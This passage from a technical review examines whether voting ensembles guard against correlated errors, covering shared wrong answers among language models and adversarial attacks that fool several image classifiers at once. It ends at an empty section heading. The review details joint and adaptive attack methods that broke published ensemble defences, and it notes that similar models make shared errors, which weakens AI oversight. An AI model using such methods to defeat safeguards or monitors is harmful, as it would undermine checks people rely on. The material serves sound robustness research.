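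Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three under a 2-of-3 vote. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same 419 failures. About 31% of all groups of three would then contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419 inputs, which accounts for nearly the whole mean of 131.

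If this reconstruction is right, those inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375. A 3-of-3 rule could give a wrong answer on them only if all three programs came from the 18, as they do in about 5% of groups. Requiring more agreement therefore protects well against a mistake that a minority of the population makes, but it would protect far less against one that nine programs in ten made.

### Shared wrong answers in language models

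Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often separately developed language models choose the same wrong answer, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
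|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed on a wrong answer more than three times as often as they would have by choosing at random. Having many possible answers therefore gives less protection than is assumed in the binomial table. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often both models err.

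Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models that shared neither. On Helm, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and about 2 points higher when the models had the same developer. On HuggingFace, agreement was nearly 8 points higher when the models shared an architecture, a larger difference than for a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy.

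Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from error consistency, which earlier researchers had devised to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the original version, two classifiers "agree" on an input if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent classifiers with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs, so 82% agreement counts as zero consistency. Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities a model assigns to each option. Zero still means no more agreement than expected from independent models, and the maximum is 1.

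They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. This may be partly because training removes accidental errors first and leaves the errors on hard inputs. In the earlier example with two levels of difficulty, a second member errs on 74% of the inputs that the first gets wrong. If better training cuts the error rate on easy inputs from 1% to 0.1% and changes nothing else, each member becomes more accurate, but the 74% rises to 88%. This is probably not the whole explanation for language models, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

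Pairwise figures do not show what happens in a large group. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Requiring all 37 to agree would have rejected most of these questions but accepted a wrong answer on the rest.

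*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate of agreement, with the models that failed on a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from access to sources, not from consensus. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because the vote answered every question and included models weaker than the best one. A rule that abstains when its members disagree might have a lower selective error than the vote, but it cannot detect an error that all of them share.

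### What this means for image classifiers

The language-model results show that models can make correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differ. Ensembles of image classifiers often vary less, and sometimes their members differ only in random seed. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that digit classifiers differing only in starting weights shared more weaknesses to adversarial attack than a group that also differed in design and training data.

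The percentages do not transfer to CIFAR-10 networks. A multiple-choice question can include a wrong option that attracts almost any model, and language models sometimes learn from each other's output. In CIFAR-10, every photograph of a truck has the same nine wrong classes, and some of them look nothing like a truck. The trend with accuracy may not transfer either, because it comes from models that differ greatly in size and training. It does not show whether two CIFAR-10 networks with 99% accuracy share a larger fraction of their errors than two with 93%.

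Salman and Liu's digit experiment gives some direct evidence on ordinary images. Coverage was 90% and selective error was 5%, so all three networks chose the same wrong digit on about 4.5% of the test set. They disagreed on only 10%, so no single network can have erred on more than 14.5%. Three independent networks with that error rate would all err on 0.3% of digits, and would choose the same wrong digit less often still. The networks actually chose the same wrong digit about 15 times as often as that 0.3%, despite their different designs. Networks trained on more than the 1,000 digits used here would make fewer errors and might share a different proportion of them.

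## Perturbations aimed at one network and at all of them

Error rates on ordinary inputs are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. The attacker needs only one perturbed version of an image on which every member of the ensemble fails, and such a version may exist even when the members share few mistakes on a test set.

### What the attacker has to do

Suppose all n members classify an input correctly and k is more than half of n. An attacker has to move k members to the same wrong class to cause a wrong answer, or n − k + 1 members off the right class to cause an abstention.

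| Rule | Members to move to one wrong class, for a wrong answer | Members to move off the right class, for an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Because the two numbers sum to n + 1, no choice of k makes both attacks hard. Under the 3-of-5 rule, each attack must fool three members, and the outcome depends on whether those three give the same wrong answer. If all three classify a perturbed 4 as a 9, the ensemble answers "9", but if one of them classifies it as a 7 instead, the ensemble abstains.

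### Any wrong class or a chosen one

An attacker without access to an ensemble's members has to rely on perturbations that transfer from other networks. In 2016 it looked as if such perturbations would mostly cause abstentions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network and tried them on the other four. Perturbations designed to produce any wrong class fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Perturbations designed to produce a chosen class always succeeded on the network they were computed on, but the other networks gave that class for only 0% to 4% of the photographs.

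If a perturbation leads five members to choose five different wrong classes, a consensus rule abstains. Liu and colleagues computed one-step perturbations against a single network and examined the photographs that fooled two networks at once. The two networks gave the same wrong label for 13% to 35% of these photographs. Random choice would produce the same label about 0.1% of the time, so the networks shared some mistakes, but most pairs of wrong answers differed.

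This protection depends on having many classes. When the digit classifiers tested by Goodfellow and colleagues were fooled, they agreed on the same wrong class more than half of the time. With only two classes, every perturbation that transfers counts towards a wrong consensus.

How well a perturbation transfers to other networks also depends on its size. The perturbations above changed the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Perturbations of only 1.2 to 1.6 still fooled the network they were aimed at every time, but fooled the others on at most 16% of photographs.

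### Transfer in 2026

Attacks have improved a great deal since then. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred of them under the same conditions. Most used the gradients of one network, ResNet-50, and could change each pixel by at most 16. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 and on seven other undefended networks, including four transformers, which have a quite different design.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Seven other networks |
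|---|---|---|
| Ten plain gradient steps, any wrong class | 99.6% | 7.5% to 36.5% |
| Best attack, any wrong class | 99.8% | 90.6% to 98.8% |
| Best attack, chosen class | 100% | 41.5% to 93.6% |

Plain gradient steps exploit peculiarities of the source network. Better attacks compute the gradient on many altered copies of the image (for example, resized, rotated or mixed with other images) and combine the results. A perturbation that works on all the copies is less likely to depend on those peculiarities.

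These rates are high enough to defeat a rule that requires unanimity. For ResNet-50 and the four networks on which the chosen-class attack worked best, the attack failed on 0%, 6.4%, 11.4%, 15.7% and 19.5% of the images, which adds up to 53%. Even if no two failures fell on the same image, an ensemble of these five networks would unanimously give the attacker's class on the remaining 47%. The attacker needed the weights of only one member, though a high confidence threshold might reject some of these images.

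An ensemble member trained on perturbed images would help against this particular attack, which made one such network predict the chosen class on only 0.2% of images. Another attack in the comparison succeeded on 45.2% of images against the same network, although it did worse against the ordinary networks (13.0% to 34.3%).

### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks to the training data. According to the paper, images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well on new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Because these features are in the data, networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature misleads all of them.

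Researchers tested this explanation by training several network designs on data in which only non-robust features were useful. The designs that then did better on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by transferred perturbations after normal training. If the explanation is right, networks with different random seeds would still learn the same useful but fragile patterns, which undermines the premise that errors come from accidents of training.

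The effect appears even in linear classifiers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two that were trained to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. They learned similar weights and therefore have similar adversarial perturbations.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general these features are. It reports that they are useful only to networks trained with the same kind of objective, and that perturbations transfer poorly between, for example, ordinary classification training and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image. The members of a typical consensus ensemble all learn by ordinary classification, so this poor transfer gives them little protection. But the result suggests that mixing training objectives might reduce shared weaknesses more than changing the random seed.

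Shared features may also explain how a perturbation computed on one network can make another network predict a class the attacker chose. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that these perturbations transfer better when the attacker computes them on a slightly hardened network. Perturbations computed this way alter many features that other networks also use, and depend less on a few very fragile features that another network may lack.

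### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the range of perturbations available to an attacker by looking for mutually perpendicular ones that each fool a network on the same image. To raise the loss enough, each perturbation must have a cosine of at least some α with the gradient. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can meet this condition, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most one. A required cosine of 0.2, for example, allows up to 25 directions.

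For two fully connected MNIST networks and perturbations of L2 length up to 5, an average of 44 such directions per image fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

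Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before each network changes its label. The first MNIST network's boundary was 1.64 away on average along the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary differed from it by only 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore typically fool both networks. Tests that stop at the first boundary, like that of Salman and colleagues, don't detect when a slightly longer perturbation would fool both.

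However, perturbations do not always transfer between classifiers, at least on specially designed data. The same paper constructs a variant of MNIST on which a linear and a quadratic classifier are both accurate and easy to fool, but not with the same perturbations.

### The smallest perturbation that flips k linear classifiers

A joint attack is easiest to analyse for linear classifiers with two classes, because their boundaries are flat. Let m be the distance from the input to member i's boundary and uᵢ the vector of length one that points straight at it. A perturbation δ brings the input to the boundary or past it if

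uᵢ · δ ≥ m

Suppose k members have the same margin m, and the cosine between any two of their unit vectors is c, with c at least 0. Adding up the k conditions gives

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) · δ ≥ km

The sum of the unit vectors has length √(k + k(k − 1)c). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the perturbation must have at least the length

‖δ‖ = km / √(k + k(k − 1)c) = m · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

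A perturbation of this length along the sum of the unit vectors is enough to reach every boundary, because it moves the input equally far towards each one. An arbitrarily small extra step then takes the input across. The table gives the length as a multiple of m.

| Members to flip | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
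| 4 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 |
| Upper limit, m/√c | none | 3.16 | 1.41 |

If the members have nothing in common (c = 0), the required perturbation length grows with the square root of k, so an attacker facing a 5-of-5 rule needs a perturbation 2.24 times as long as for a single network. At c = 0.5 the factor is only 1.29, and adding more members cannot raise it above 1.41. In both cases the protection is far weaker than the exponential protection predicted by assuming independent errors.

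The table also gives the perturbation length needed to force an abstention, assuming members withdraw their support at the boundary. At c = 0.5, forcing a wrong answer from the 4-of-5 rule takes a perturbation of length 1.26m, and forcing an abstention takes 1.15m. For the 5-of-5 rule, the lengths are 1.29m and m, respectively. In a real ensemble the margins differ, and the attacker can choose the members that are easiest to move.

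The example shows why a perturbation's failure to transfer is weak evidence of safety. An attack along u₁ alone moves c times as far toward the other members' boundaries as toward the first member's, so it needs a length of m/c to flip them. At c = 0.1, that length is 10m. A perturbation of length 1.89m along u₁ would therefore fool only the first member, but a joint attack of the same length fools all five.

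### Where the linear picture stops holding

The gradients of deep networks can be almost perpendicular even when the networks share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks and found that the average cosine between the gradients of two networks was between 0.01 and 0.04. If the decision boundaries were flat and the margins equal, then at a cosine of 0.02 a perturbation along one network's gradient would have to be 50 times the margin to fool another network. Yet the five networks' boundaries lay close together when Liu and colleagues plotted them around one photograph.

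The plot also showed that moving the photograph against the gradient, which should make the networks more certain of the right class, did so only at first. The networks soon misclassified the photograph, much sooner than when it was moved in a random direction, and a linear classifier cannot behave this way. Some methods of training diverse ensembles aim for almost perpendicular gradients at the original image, but the plot shows that such gradients do not guarantee that a joint attack will need a long perturbation.

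Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about the fiftieth direction. An attacker who must cross several members' boundaries at once therefore has many short routes across each one.

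Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries curve more near adversarial inputs than between two ordinary test images. Training on perturbed images moved the boundaries farther away and made them flatter. The linear formula is therefore probably more accurate for networks trained this way than for ordinary ones.

### Joint attacks on deep networks

A joint attack on deep networks can take small gradient steps on a quantity averaged over the members. Liu and colleagues averaged the softmax values of four of their five networks and searched for a perturbation that raised the average for a chosen class. Depending on which network they omitted, the attacked networks assigned that class to 63% to 99% of photographs, and the omitted network assigned it to 11% to 46%.

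When they left out GoogLeNet, the four success rates were 83%, 87%, 90% and 99%. The failure rates add up to 41%, so all four networks gave the chosen class on at least 59 of the 100 photographs. A 4-of-5 rule without an effective confidence threshold would have returned the attacker's answer for all of these. The perturbations were large, though, with a root mean square of about 30, so a limit of 16 per pixel would rule them out.

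Wang and colleagues tested the same averaging method within that limit, again on four networks. Three gave the chosen class on about 99% or more of images, but the fourth did so on only 40.4%. If confidence is ignored, a 3-of-4 rule would have been wrong on at least 98% of images and a 4-of-4 rule on about 40%.

Unanimity did better here partly because the attack was not designed for it. Once three of the four networks are certain of the chosen class, the average is already 0.75 and the attack gains little by fooling the fourth. An adaptive attack would instead try to raise s(c), the k-th highest value for the chosen class, which the rule compares with its threshold, so it would concentrate on the networks it has not yet fooled.

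Megyeri (2023), in *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, describes an attack that treats each member as a separate condition. At each iteration, it replaces the networks with linear approximations, which gives the same kind of inequalities as in the linear example, but with a different direction and margin for each member. It then takes a limited step towards satisfying them and repeats with new approximations.

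On ImageNet, this attack made all the networks in sets of up to six give the same wrong label. It could also make each network give a different, randomly chosen wrong label. In both cases, the perturbations were too small to see. Sets that mixed designs resisted somewhat better than sets of similar networks of different sizes, but the attack found a suitable perturbation in every scenario Megyeri examined.

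An earlier version of the attack fooled all eight members of a CIFAR-10 ensemble on each of the 4,335 test images that they had all classified correctly. The perturbations were somewhat larger than for a single network, but averaged less than 1.5% of the pixel range. The eight networks differed only in the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, so they may have been unusually alike. The search also stopped once every member was wrong, whether or not they agreed on the same wrong class, so the result does not show how often a unanimity rule would have given an answer instead of abstaining.

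The same experiment included attacks that had to fool one member at a time while the other seven still classified the image correctly. These attacks also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, with very small perturbations. Each would have broken unanimity and made the ensemble abstain.

### When the averaged gradient is the weaker attack

An older experiment seems to show that ensembles resist attacks aimed at all their members well. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten networks from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. They attacked the ensemble with the gradient of one member and with the average of all ten gradients. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy after these attacks.

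| Data and attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step, ε = 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, eight steps, ε = 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one step, ε = 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps, ε = 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

The attack that averaged the gradients of all ten networks did more damage than the attack that used only one network's gradient when each took one step, but less when each took eight. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients point towards different maxima of the loss and interfere with each other.

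The step size probably made this worse. On MNIST, each step changed a pixel by 0.025, so eight steps could reach the limit of 0.2 only if they all went in the same direction. Whenever the averaged gradient changed sign for a pixel, that pixel ended up short of the limit. The CIFAR-10 attack had the same problem, with eight steps of 0.0025 and a limit of 0.02. The steps in the 40-step attack of Mądry and colleagues add up to more than its limit, so a pixel can reverse direction and still reach the limit.

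The 88.8% is therefore better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong ensemble. An attacker could have used one member's gradient instead, which left 65.2%. Neither figure applies directly to a k-of-n rule, because an averaging ensemble always answers, while a consensus rule might have rejected many of the inputs that the averaging ensemble got wrong.

The result also depended on how the members differed. Using slightly different designs gave almost the same result as varying only the starting weights (46.1% and 45.2%, respectively, for the one-step averaged attack on MNIST). Training each member on a random resample of the data, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples, raised the figure to 57.2%.

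### How many perturbations it takes to break a pool

Success rates for single networks do not show whether the same perturbation fools them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore count perturbations. For one image and a pool of M networks, they define systemic adversarial robustness as

SAR = (smallest number of perturbed inputs that together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the pool) / M

A network counts as fooled if at least one of the inputs changes its label. Suppose one perturbed digit fools 12 of 20 networks and another fools 5 of the remaining 8. Together they fool 17 networks, or 85%. If no single input can fool that many, the robustness at 85% coverage is 2/20, or 0.1. A value of 1/20 would mean that one input is enough.

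Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they estimate it with a joint attack. The attack targets all the networks at once, sets aside those it fools, and restarts on the rest until it has fooled the required share. On MNIST it takes 40 steps from each of three random starting points, and the steps add up to 2.5 times the limit. The estimate can be too high because the attack may miss a perturbation that fools more networks.

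If no single permitted change to an image can fool 17 of the 20 networks, a 17-of-20 rule cannot give a wrong answer on that image, assuming that all the networks classified the original correctly. An estimate of the measure above 1/20 does not prove that no such change exists, because the attack may have missed one. Even a change that fools 17 networks may lead them to different wrong classes, in which case the rule abstains.

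Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of 20 digit classifiers:

| Pool | What differs between members | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also training samples, image alterations and regularisation | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also network design, with 16 convolutional and 4 fully connected networks | 99.2% |

At a limit of 0.05, it took substantially more distinct perturbations to fool the high-diversity pool than either of the other two. It also took more at larger limits. Some of the difference may arise because the convolutional networks are individually harder to fool, which also raises the count, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

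Their next experiment separates the two better. They trained a teacher network to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 more digits, and continued training all 20 high-diversity networks on those labels. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed. Some of this effect may come from training on the same additional images rather than from sharing a teacher. Fine-tuning language models on a common teacher's outputs also tended to reduce the number of distinct attacks needed to break a pool.

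Labelling data with an existing network is an easy way to train many members, but this experiment suggests that it can weaken a consensus rule without making any single member look worse. A developer would have to attack the members jointly to detect the weakness.

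## Training networks to fail in different ways

Training members separately does not reliably give them different weaknesses, so researchers have tried to create these differences during training by rewarding members for disagreeing or giving each member a different task. Some of the resulting ensembles abstain when members disagree, and others average the members' outputs and always answer.

These methods are easy to overrate because a standard attack finds few joint perturbations whether training has made them rarer or only made them harder for that attack to find. Distinguishing these cases requires an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

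### Specialists that have to agree

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) noticed that networks mostly misclassify perturbed images of one class into a few wrong classes. For each class, they listed the wrong classes that account for at least 80% of these errors. They trained one network on only the listed classes and another on only the remaining ones. With ten classes, this gave 20 specialists, and they added one generalist trained on all ten classes.

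Each of the ten pairs of specialists divides the classes between its two networks, so every class belongs to ten specialists. The generalist can also vote for any class, so a class can get up to 11 votes. If a class gets all 11, the ensemble averages the softmax values of the networks that voted for it. Otherwise, it averages the softmax values of all 21 networks. In either case, the ensemble rejects the input if the highest average is below a threshold.

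At a threshold of 0.5, this amounts to a unanimity rule. Only 11 of the 21 networks can give any particular class a nonzero probability. If one of them prefers another class, it contributes at most 0.5, and the other ten contribute at most 1 each, so the average over all 21 cannot exceed 10.5/21 = 0.5. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks*, derive a slightly looser limit of 0.5 + 1/(2M) for M networks. Their proof also assumes that networks give almost no probability to classes they do not choose.

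The 2017 test used perturbations computed on a separate network, and the ensemble gave most of those it misclassified a confidence below 0.5. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked the ensemble with full knowledge of its weights and voting rule. For each digit x they chose a wrong class t at random and searched for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), t), summed over the networks Fⱼ that can vote for t

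The first term keeps the change small, J falls as a network's output moves towards t, and c sets the balance between the two terms. They attacked the digits that the ensemble classified correctly in a sample of 100 test digits. For each one, the search found a change that made all 11 networks vote for the attacker's class.

The perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.50, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 0.09 across 784 pixels. This length was 81.2% greater than for a single network. Part of the increase may come from the random choice of target, since the single-network figure appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong class. Even the full increase, a factor of about 1.8, is well below the factor of √11, or about 3.3, that eleven linear classifiers with unrelated directions and equal margins would require.

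Abbasi and colleagues correctly argue that the specialists for the true class cannot all be fooled into the same wrong class, because at least one of them was not trained on that class. This does not protect the ensemble. To make a 4 pass as a 9, the attacker needs the votes of the 11 networks trained on 9, and the specialists trained on 4 but not 9 do not affect those votes. Some of the 11 were not trained on 4s, so even the unperturbed digit is unfamiliar to them, and they may already classify it as a 9.

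The 2020 paper reports new tests. The table gives the share of perturbed CIFAR-10 images that each system misclassified and accepted.

| Attack | Single network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, computed on another network | 59.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Two large steps, computed on the system itself | 86.2% | 42.7% | 34.1% |
| Ten small steps, computed on the system itself | 93.9% | 45.8% | 34.2% |

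Most of the improvement over a single network comes from using five ordinary networks, and the specialists add a smaller amount. The specialists also do worse on ordinary photographs. In the first test, the single network misclassified or needlessly rejected 12.1% of these photographs, compared with 18.5% for the five networks and 21.3% for the specialists.

These attacks followed the gradient of the ensemble's average, which changes whenever the set of averaged networks changes. He and colleagues had avoided this problem by targeting the networks whose votes they needed. Abbasi and colleagues used the same method but computed the perturbations on a second specialist ensemble instead of the one under test. The tested ensemble still accepted 26 of 100 perturbed digits, although some of these were visibly distorted. This result measures how well perturbations transfer between two such ensembles,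 so it does not show whether the tested ensemble would resist an attacker with full access to it.

### Vetoes from other kinds of detector

An ensemble's members can also use different methods. He et al. combined three published detectors of adversarial perturbations for CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise perturbed images, and the third measured how unusual an image's internal representation was.

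The attack needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors, compared with 0.11 to fool the classifier alone. Perturbations that evaded one detector often evaded the others. More than 90% of those made against either trained detector also evaded the third detector, while those made against the third evaded the trained detectors only 18% to 21% of the time. A veto system therefore gains little from adding a detector that misses almost all perturbations designed against the others.

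He and colleagues also broke feature squeezing, a method that runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. The method rejects the image if the three sets of softmax values differ too much. On CIFAR-10, the average difference was 0.168 for attacked images and 0.225 for ordinary ones. An attack that also optimizes for agreement can therefore make the network's outputs more consistent on a perturbed image than on an ordinary one.

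### Penalising agreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained N members together to be accurate on ordinary images and to disagree on noisy ones. If σₙ(x) is the list of softmax values from member n, and x̃ is the image x with a random amount between −η and η added to each pixel, the loss is

J = −(1/N) · Σ ln σₙʸ(x) + λ · (mean of σₙ(x̃) · σₘ(x̃) over all pairs of members)

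The first term is the usual training loss for the correct class y. The dot product in the second term is the probability that two members would draw the same class if each drew one at random according to its softmax values. The penalty applies even when both members are right about the noisy image, so λ has to balance accuracy against disagreement.

At test time, each member ranks the classes from 0 (most likely) to 9 (least likely). The ensemble adds up the ranks for each class and rejects the image if the smallest sum exceeds a threshold. For five CIFAR-10 members, the threshold was 5. This is much looser than a consensus rule, because a class passes if all five members rank it second, which gives a sum of 5.

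The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who has the weights. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all images that received a wrong answer.

| Input | Rejected | Correct among accepted | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15% |
| Photographs with random noise | 39.2% | 83.9% | 10% |
| One large gradient step | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
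| Repeated small steps | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Small steps that also raise agreement | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49% |

The ensemble caught nearly every one-step perturbation and about half of those made in small steps. Random noise and one-step perturbations may affect these networks similarly, since both change most pixels by a similar amount. Training on random noise trains members to disagree at random points around an image, but an attacker searches for the points where they still agree.

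The last row comes from an attack that Bagnall and colleagues designed against their own defence. It raises both terms of the loss to make the members wrong and make them agree. Rejections fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed, because many of the extra accepted images were correctly classified. Judged by detection rate alone, this second attack would have looked much stronger than the first. Both attacks produced wrong answers for about half of the photographs, so the defence fails even when the attack doesn't target the agreement term.

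### Different labels for perturbed images

*n-ML* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2019) is inspired by N-version programming. Each member of the ensemble learns the correct labels for ordinary images but its own permutation of the labels for perturbed ones. For example, one member may classify a perturbed 4 as a 7, and another may classify it as a 1. The members vote, and the ensemble abstains if no class gets enough votes.

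This method directly addresses the main danger for a consensus rule because it tries to make errors different, not just rarer. But it needs many classes. Ten classes give only nine wrong labels to share out, so a tenth member would have to repeat one. A two-class task, such as predicting death or survival, has only one wrong label, so the method has nothing to permute.

The protection also depends on the members distinguishing perturbed images from ordinary ones, and training can only use perturbations that some attack has produced. An attacker who knows the method would look for perturbations that make the members respond as they would to an ordinary image of the wrong class, because the members have learned to agree on ordinary images.

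### Spreading the runner-up classes

Adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the members' first choices alone and makes their remaining predictions differ. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it, training minimises

L = Σ CE(fₘ(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · Vol²

CE is the usual loss for member m, and H is the entropy of the combined prediction. Vol is the volume spanned by the members' softmax vectors after removing the leading class and scaling each vector to length one. For two members, Vol² equals one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors.

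Suppose two members recognise a truck. One gives 0.08 to "automobile" and 0.02 to "ship", and the other does the reverse. The cosine between these pairs of values is 0.47 and Vol² is 0.78. If both members gave the same values, Vol² would be zero. The reward for a higher Vol² is meant to make a perturbation push each member towards its own runner-up, so that a consensus rule abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. But the reward applies to the training images themselves and does not constrain the members' predictions a short distance away.

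ADP averages its members' predictions and never abstains. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy for the strongest ADP ensemble on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the customary limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally reported, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
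| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then follows the edge of the wrong region back towards the original image. Getting down to 7% required little more than time. The original attack took only ten steps, each one tenth of the limit, and the tests of Strauss and colleagues had the same weakness.

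The published results contained warning signs. At a perturbation limit of 0.02, ADP seemed more accurate than a leading network trained on perturbed images (30.4% against 27.8%), even though ADP was not trained on such images. Attacks that started from the original image also worked better than attacks from a random point nearby, which is unusual when attacks have run long enough.

A k-of-n rule might have rejected some of the images that made the averaged prediction wrong. But the reported 48.4% is not evidence of diversity, because it came from an attack that stopped too early.

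### Giving each member its own binary task

Another 2019 defence, by Verma and Swami, gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains each member to predict one digit of it. One member might separate cats, trucks and ships from everything else, and another might separate cats, frogs and airplanes. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs, so the answer can stay the same even if a few digits are wrong.

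Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.031, the customary limit. They also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that the attack was not working properly, because changes of that size can turn every image into the same flat grey.

The cause was a numerical problem in the code, which squeezed each output into the range from zero to one and then took logarithms twice, destroying much of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations from their copy of the ensemble and used a loss that compares raw scores, and accuracy fell below 20%. When they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, accuracy fell below 5%.

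They leave readers to work out whether the ensemble would be harder to fool if it answered only when all digits matched a codeword. The linear example from the previous section gives a rough answer. Suppose there are 32 members and two codewords differ in 16 places. An attacker must flip 9 members to make the wrong codeword the closest, and all 16 to match it exactly. With equal margins and unrelated directions, the required perturbation grows from 3 to 4 times the margin. If the directions have a cosine of 0.1, it grows by only 13%, from 2.24 to 2.53 times the margin. But flipping any single digit would then make the ensemble abstain.

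A third ensemble in the study, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, most of which already came with some adaptive evaluation. They conclude that the published tests could not support the claims, not that the underlying ideas are worthless. They also found that adding many of the defences to training on perturbed images gave worse results than that training alone, because the defence weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

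### Pushing the gradients apart

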